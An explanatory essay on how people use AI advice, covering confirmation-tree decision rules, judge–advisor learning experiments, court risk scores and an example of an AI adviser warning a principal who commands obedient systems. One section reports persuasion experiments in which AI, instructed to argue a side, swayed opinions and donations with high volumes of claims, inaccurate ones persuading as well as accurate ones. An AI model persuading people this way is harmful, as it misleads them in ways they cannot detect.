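Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as entirely new evidence when it partly repeated what they had already seen. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes this overlap in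 a general model, where whether an AI's help improves a decision depends partly on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows.

Berger and colleagues propose a rule, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, that keeps a person in charge without asking her to weigh advice. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, judges the case and breaks the tie.

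Berger and colleagues simulated the tree on the ten datasets, which hold over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. They took answers that people had given without advice, formed every possible pair of first judge and tiebreaker, and counted how often the result was right. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 on average. For beer reviews, the gain was too small to matter.

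The gain comes from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed. On average, these were about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right on 21 of them. The table shows how many of the 34 each method gets right, calculated from Berger and colleagues' percentages.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
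| The person always keeps her own answer | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The person decides after seeing the AI's answer | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person decides without seeing it | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

When the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time, compared with 34% for advised people. The tiebreaker rejected only 47% of the AI's mistakes. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the tiebreaker would have been equally accurate in both situations, so the AI must tend to fail on cases that people also find hard.

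On these averages, the tree does no better than the AI alone, but it does better than advised people. Berger and colleagues report that in the datasets where advised people already outperformed the AI, the tree widened that lead. The tree appeals mainly to organisations that must have a person approve decisions, for legal or ethical reasons, and want to lose as little accuracy as possible in doing so.

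The tree also needed a second person on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Berger and colleagues did not test what that person could have added to the ordinary arrangement. The tree's results depended heavily on who broke the ties. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the weakest third of people gained 17 points over AI advice when someone from the strongest third broke their ties. With a tiebreaker from the weakest third, the tree did slightly worse than AI advice.

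### Why advised people fall short

Berger and colleagues explain the result with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily she says yes. Here, saying yes means taking the AI's answer over her own. Her *hit rate* is the share of correct advice she follows, and her *false alarm rate* is the share of wrong advice she follows. The two rates are used to calculate her *discrimination*, which is zero if she follows correct and wrong advice equally often, and her *response bias*, which is her general tendency to take or refuse advice.

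With *h* for the person's accuracy and *a* for the AI's, and assuming independent errors, the two methods get these shares of cases right:

tree = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

advice = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − h)a(hit rate)

The first term in each covers the cases where both are right from the start. The other terms cover disagreements, whose outcome depends on the tiebreaker's accuracy in the case of the tree, and on the ability to judge advice in the case of the advised person.

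A hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20% imply poor discrimination, about 0.43, and a strong tendency to reject advice. Someone with the same discrimination but the ideal willingness to take advice would get about 21.5 of the 34 disagreements right, four more than people managed but only half a case more than if she had always followed the AI. Someone with a discrimination of 2, who follows 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice, would get almost 29 right. Persuading people to trust a good AI therefore gets them roughly to its level, and they can do much better than the AI only if they get better at spotting its mistakes.

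The model correctly predicted which method would win in 37 of 41 comparisons. In the 16 comparisons with explained advice, the tree was better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The model also explains those three, which all came from a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided, people were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. With those figures, the first formula gives the tree an accuracy of 69%, because the tiebreaker is in effect guessing too, and a second opinion is worth having only from someone who can do the task.

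### What the judge learns from advice

A rule that withholds the AI's answer from the judge also stops her learning from it. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) examined whether advice on one question improves the judge's first estimate on the next, and found that she can learn a lot.

In Schultze and colleagues' first experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. After ten questions without advice, some students received an earlier participant's estimate on each of the next 20 questions, while others received no advice. The initial estimates of students without advice were off by 70% on average. Students with advice made their initial estimates before seeing the advice on that question, yet they were off by only 49% if they had the same adviser throughout and 46% if the adviser changed each time. Moving towards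 the advice afterwards reduced their error by only another 5 percentage points. The researchers attributed 83% of the benefit of advice to learning and 17% to weighting.

The students had probably learned roughly how large the answers should be. Someone whose estimates are always far above the adviser's can start guessing lower without learning anything new about Lisbon or Oslo. Judges should learn less in this way when they already know roughly what a sensible answer looks like, and Schultze and colleagues expect less of this learning when judge and adviser understand the task equally well.

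Poor advice did little harm. In the second experiment, students estimated the weights of objects such as a hammer. Good and middling advisers improved the initial estimates students made later, while the worst, whose own estimates were off by 523%, made no reliable difference. In the third experiment, which returned to distances, 84% of students improved with the best adviser and 55% with the worst. Knowing the adviser's rank did not significantly affect learning, so the students were mostly judging the advice by its plausibility. They might not have noticed an adviser who was consistently wrong by a believable amount.

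This is a reason to prefer having the judge answer before seeing the advice, even if she doesn't weigh it well. Users of the confirmation tree could get the same benefit if someone showed them the AI's answers after the decision was final. Berger and colleagues worry that people who lean on AI advice will lose their skills, and practice at answering first could plausibly protect against that. The experiments lasted one session, so they don't show whether the improvement persists over a year of daily advice.

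### Signs that a consultation is failing

A judge who records her first answer, the advice and her final decision can check those records for the following signs, and an organisation can do the same with its staff's records.

- The weight she gives the advice never varies. If she moves equally far towards it when she knows something the adviser doesn't and when she knows nothing special, she is averaging by habit, like the baker.
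- She agrees with every confident adviser. The test is to take the cases that turned out one way or the other and compare how often she followed right advice with how often she followed wrong advice. If the two rates are close, she is responding to the tone. With a chatbot, she can also ask for the best case for the opposite answer and see whether it convinces her just as easily.
- She asks for advice after the decision. The letters are already in their envelopes, or her question is about how to word them and not whether to send them. A first answer on paper is not a decision as long as she can say what would change it, but if no reply from the adviser could stop the letters, she isn't consulting anyone.

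## What the findings predict when a capable AI advises someone who commands obedient systems

None of the experiments so far ended with participants giving an order to a machine. Predicting what a principal will do when an AI advises her and she then instructs an obedient system therefore means extending findings about estimates, puzzles and punishments to a situation that nobody seems to have tested as a whole. The findings also disagree, since estimation experiments suggest that she will use too little of the advice, while chatbot experiments suggest that she will follow it too readily.

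### A hundred instructions

Suppose a principal intends to give 100 instructions, of which 30 are flawed, like the landlord's order to send a warning to every late tenant. An AI adviser reviews each instruction before she gives it. It correctly warns her about 27 of the 30 flawed instructions (90%) and wrongly warns her about 7 of the 70 sound ones (10%). If she heeds a warning, she drops the instruction. Every other instruction goes to a system that carries it out as written.

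| How she responds | Flawed instructions carried out | Sound instructions dropped | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no adviser | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Heeds 40% of all warnings | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Heeds 34% of right warnings and 20% of wrong ones | 21 | 1 | 22 |
| Heeds 90% of all warnings | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Heeds 93% of right warnings and 80% of wrong ones | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Heeds every warning | 3 | 7 | 10 |
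| Heeds 90% of right warnings and 20% of wrong ones | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Two of these rows use measured rates. The 34% and 20% come from Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, where people answered before they saw the AI's advice. The 93% and 80% come from the people who opened the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. So a principal could plausibly heed 40% of warnings or 90% of them, depending on how they encounter the advice.

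At 40%, 19 flawed instructions get through. Human assistants might question a third of those, which would leave about 13, but an obedient system carries out all 19.

The more readily a principal heeds warnings, the more her results depend on the quality of her adviser. Suppose a worse adviser warns about 60% of the flawed instructions and 30% of the sound ones. A principal who heeds 90% of its warnings would make 33 mistakes, three more than she would make without advice, while one who heeds 40% would make 31. With the better adviser, the first principal would make 12 mistakes and the second 22.

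How many warnings she should heed also depends on how often her instructions are flawed. If only 5 in 100 were flawed, the good adviser would give 4 or 5 right warnings and 9 or 10 wrong ones. Heeding them all would produce 10 mistakes, compared with 5 if she ignored them. With this adviser, heeding every warning reduces mistakes only if more than 10 in 100 instructions are flawed. A careful principal may therefore be right to ignore most warnings.

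The example is harsh in one way, because a warning doesn't have to lead the landlord to drop her instruction. If she phones the tenant before deciding, a wrong warning takes up only a few minutes of her time.

### When the principal already has a plan

The findings on discounting predict that a principal will ignore more correct advice from a better adviser. If she gives 30 flawed instructions and heeds 40% of warnings, she ignores 16 correct warnings from an adviser that spots 90% of the flaws, but only 9 from one that spots half. The Milan participants likewise fell furthest short of the ideal judge with their most accurate adviser.

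This finding should carry over when the principal has settled on an instruction and the adviser objects briefly. Most warnings are like that, since they respond to an instruction. It should carry over less well when the warning contains a fact that settles the matter. For example, a landlord who learns that a tenant is in hospital doesn't need to decide how much weight the adviser's opinion deserves.

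A principal can also make good advice less accurate by mixing in her own opinion. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, describes a strategic foresight tournament in which adding human judgment to an AI's made the results less accurate, and attributes this to noise in human judgment. The formula for the best weight predicts this result when one forecaster is much better than the other and the weaker one knows little that the stronger one doesn't. The landlord may have more to add because she knows her tenants.

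See and colleagues found that power makes people more confident and less willing to use advice, so the people whose instructions matter most may be the least likely to take an AI's advice. Someone in command who heeded only 20% of the warnings would let almost 25 flawed instructions through. One explanation for the effect of power, that powerful people see experts as rivals, may not apply when the adviser is software. But someone whose systems never object may come to feel more powerful than someone with human staff, though that is a guess.

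People in command have rejected a machine's correct output in at least one famous case. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, went with their own wrong judgment. Anxious people relied on advice more in the laboratory, so this case is a reason not to treat those results as a general rule.

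### Advice to court judges

Criminal courts have used machine advice for years, mostly as scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. The court judge sees the score before deciding on bail, sentence or parole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research, most of it American, and concluded that these scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

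The strongest evidence comes from the first randomised trial in a working court, which tested a score called the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. When court judges had the score, they agreed with its recommendation 70% of the time, though many of those decisions might have been the same without it. They made about as many errors of each kind with the score as without it. Laboratory participants who saw a similar score changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. In Virginia, where courts have used a sentencing score since 2003, its influence shrank over time.

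A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies looks more encouraging. It found less imprisonment and slightly less reoffending where courts used such tools, but it rated the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that court judges rely too heavily on the scores. That doesn't mean the judges rely on them too little, because the scores are not very accurate. When one defendant went on to reoffend or miss a hearing and another did not, the usual bail scores rank the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who analysed the randomised trial, found that the score alone misclassified more defendants than court judges did without it. Court judges therefore lose little by ignoring such scores.

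Some court judges also seem to know when to ignore a score. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances, which the researchers had to collect from the case reports. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct.

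The evidence from courts therefore gives some support to the view that advice changes decisions too little to make an obedient system safe. But the advice came from risk scores, which are weak advisers, and a judge couldn't ask for the reasons behind a defendant's score.

### When the adviser can argue

Shaw and Nave's results predict a different failure. A principal who starts by asking a chatbot what to do may pass its answer to the obedient system without checking it, and then nobody has examined the instruction. The prediction should hold when she has no plan of her own, the answer sounds complete and checking it takes effort. Most research on reliance doesn't cover this situation. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the studies that became common around 2020 borrowed the judge-advisor framework but typically tested systems that predict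 a label rather than hold a conversation.

Having a view beforehand may not protect her from a long conversation either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again.

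In the first two experiments, AI moved people about 14 points further than a neutral chat did. Randomly chosen people moved them 5 points further, and competitive debaters, four of them former world champions, moved them 8. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 10 points, but the improvement could be due to chance. Professional canvassers had an effect of 7 points. Of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, none was reliably above the AI's average.

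The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could say. It replied within a second, in almost 300 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well.

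The accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong. If principals are like these participants, they won't notice an AI adviser's errors, so its accuracy will depend on whoever builds and instructs it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this gives the suppliers of such systems influence even when everybody has equal access to them. The same AI could also persuade thousands of principals of the same mistake in the same week, whereas a human adviser's mistakes affect one office.

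The effect extended to donations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years increased them by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. But an obedient system can act before the effect fades. If the landlord gives her order at the end of the conversation, the system sends the letters while she is most persuaded, and she may have returned to her old opinion by the time the tenants have left.

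These AIs had instructions to persuade, which an adviser normally doesn't. The participants were also paid to take part, had no history with the AI, and had nothing of their own at stake. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0), which may help officials who know their field. So the experiments show what a capable adviser could do if someone gave it a side to argue, as when the chatbot in the savings experiment argued for one provider, but not how much an honest adviser sways people without meaning to.

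### When the principal can tell good advice from bad

The best outcome in the table occurs when the principal heeds most of the correct warnings and few of the wrong ones. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues showed that people respond to signs of quality, and feedback combined with payment helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues looked for this ability in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all 25 or younger and with some university education.

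On the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way, but the public made no such distinction.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that training can teach people how far to trust a machine, which may be right, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The recommendations were right only about half the time, whatever the description said, so the testing label gave no information about accuracy and the best policy was to ignore the recommendations. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52%, and they answered three years later, when AI was more familiar. The comparison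 can't separate the effect of military training from these differences or from whatever leads people to apply to West Point.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that training corrects one error but not the other. This figure is probably too high because it counts anyone who didn't switch as rejecting the advice. The totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the number of all easy rounds with an AI adviser (about 524 and 1,560 by design), so they seem to include trials in which people kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

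Cadets are also years away from high command. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) is the nearest study of more senior people. It surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 using a conjoint experiment, which shows people descriptions that differ in several features at once to find out which features matter. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations, so they didn't trust or distrust it across the board. But the trust people report on a questionnaire may differ from what a general does with a recommendation, and few experiments measure how leaders change real decisions after AI advice.

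We can therefore reasonably hope that good design will make advice work, but only up to a point, since even complete figures on their advisers did not help the Milan participants. Facts about the particular case should help a principal more, because they show her which warnings are wrong.

### Asking for advice, and asking for cover

All of this assumes that the principal consults the adviser. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) distinguishes consulting a tool regularly from relying on what it recommends. In the example, a principal who consulted the adviser on half of her instructions and heeded 90% of its warnings would let 18 flawed instructions through and drop 3 sound ones, about the same result as if she consulted it every time and heeded 40% of its warnings.

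Small obstacles may be enough to stop people from asking for advice. In part of the experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, participants had to type a code within seconds to see a personal AI assistant's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it in ten rounds, and three always did. Some tried but typed too slowly, and the longer codes came later in the game, so the figures reflect fatigue and failed attempts as well as unwillingness to make the effort. Even so, an adviser that appears automatically before each instruction will reach principals who would never have opened it.

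In the Zurich experiments, people escaped much of the blame for an unfair choice by delegating it. This predicts that principals will consult most readily about decisions they expect others to resent. The motive to avoid blame should be stronger in ministers and company directors, whose decisions are public, than in someone deciding alone. An obedient system may strengthen it, because the principal can't plausibly blame a machine that did exactly what she said and has only the adviser left to blame.

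But a record of the consultation can also count against her. If she overrides a warning and someone gets hurt, the log shows she had been warned. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people blame a harmful failure to act less than an equally harmful action, and a warning usually recommends not acting. A principal who fears blame might therefore heed every warning, right or wrong, or avoid asking for advice. Heeding every warning works well in the example, where four out of five are right, but it would paralyse a principal whose instructions are nearly always sound.

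### When advisers compete

Many principals will have human advisers as well as an AI, and the two may disagree. Liu and Sinchaisri modelled what an adviser should do if he expects the person he advises to get a second opinion from a personal AI.

Suppose an official believes the right budget forecast is 100 and expects the AI to tell his minister 70. The minister's own guess is 100. If she consults the AI and gives all three figures equal weight, an honest 100 from the official leaves her at 90, so he could say 130 to bring her to 100. But if she doesn't consult the AI and averages his 130 with her own guess, she ends at 115. If he thinks there is an even chance that she will consult it, his best single figure is about 109, which leaves her a little too low if she does and a little too high if she doesn't.

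The official in this example wants the minister to be right but still gives her a number he doesn't believe. In the model, his remaining error disappears if she always consults the AI or never does, because he can then correct for it exactly. A minister who wants honest figures could therefore tell her officials whether she has asked the AI, or show them its answer.

When Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this correction on participants, the average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 for unadjusted advice, though the difference could be due to chance.

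Neither this experiment nor the persuasion experiments show whether a human or an AI would have more influence when both advise the same person. Liu and Sinchaisri's participants never saw the human expert's advice beside an AI's. They gave his advice a regression weight of 0.55, the same as the personal AI's, and gave the company AI's 0.65, but the margins of error were too wide to rank the three. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants heard from one persuader at a time. An official's two-sentence objection could easily be overlooked beside 300 words from an AI, which is a reason to limit the length of the AI's answers when it advises alongside a human.

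### Instructions that express goals

The example assumes that every instruction can be judged afterwards as either flawed or sound. That works when the landlord has missed a fact. It works less well when the adviser objects to the ten-day limit itself, because the limit expresses how lenient the landlord wants to be. The weight-of-advice measure was designed for estimates, not goals. If she hears the objection and keeps her limit, she hasn't necessarily discounted good advice.

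Courts have the same difficulty. A score can estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, but the court judge also has to consider deterrence and what punishment the crime deserves. Someone has to choose the level of risk at which to lock a person up, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as a matter of values. When a court judge overrides the score, an observer often can't tell whether she made a worse prediction or had a different aim. In Virginia, court judges were more lenient than the score recommended towards some groups, and harsher towards Black defendants. The second pattern looks like prejudice, but someone who only counted overrides would not have seen it.

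Persuasion affects goals as well as estimates. In the persuasion experiments, people rated policies. Of those who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. If an adviser changes what a principal wants, she will also change her mind about which of her instructions are flawed. If she later checks how good the advice was, she will judge it by a standard the adviser helped to set.

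Even when an instruction has a right answer, the principal sees only some of the results. Researchers who study bail have the same problem, since they can find out whether released defendants reoffended but not what the jailed ones would have done. The landlord hears about the letters that should not have gone out, but never learns whether a letter she withdrew would have got the rent paid. If she heeded every warning from the adviser in the example, she would find out that the 3 instructions it missed were flawed, but not that 7 of those it persuaded her to drop were sound.
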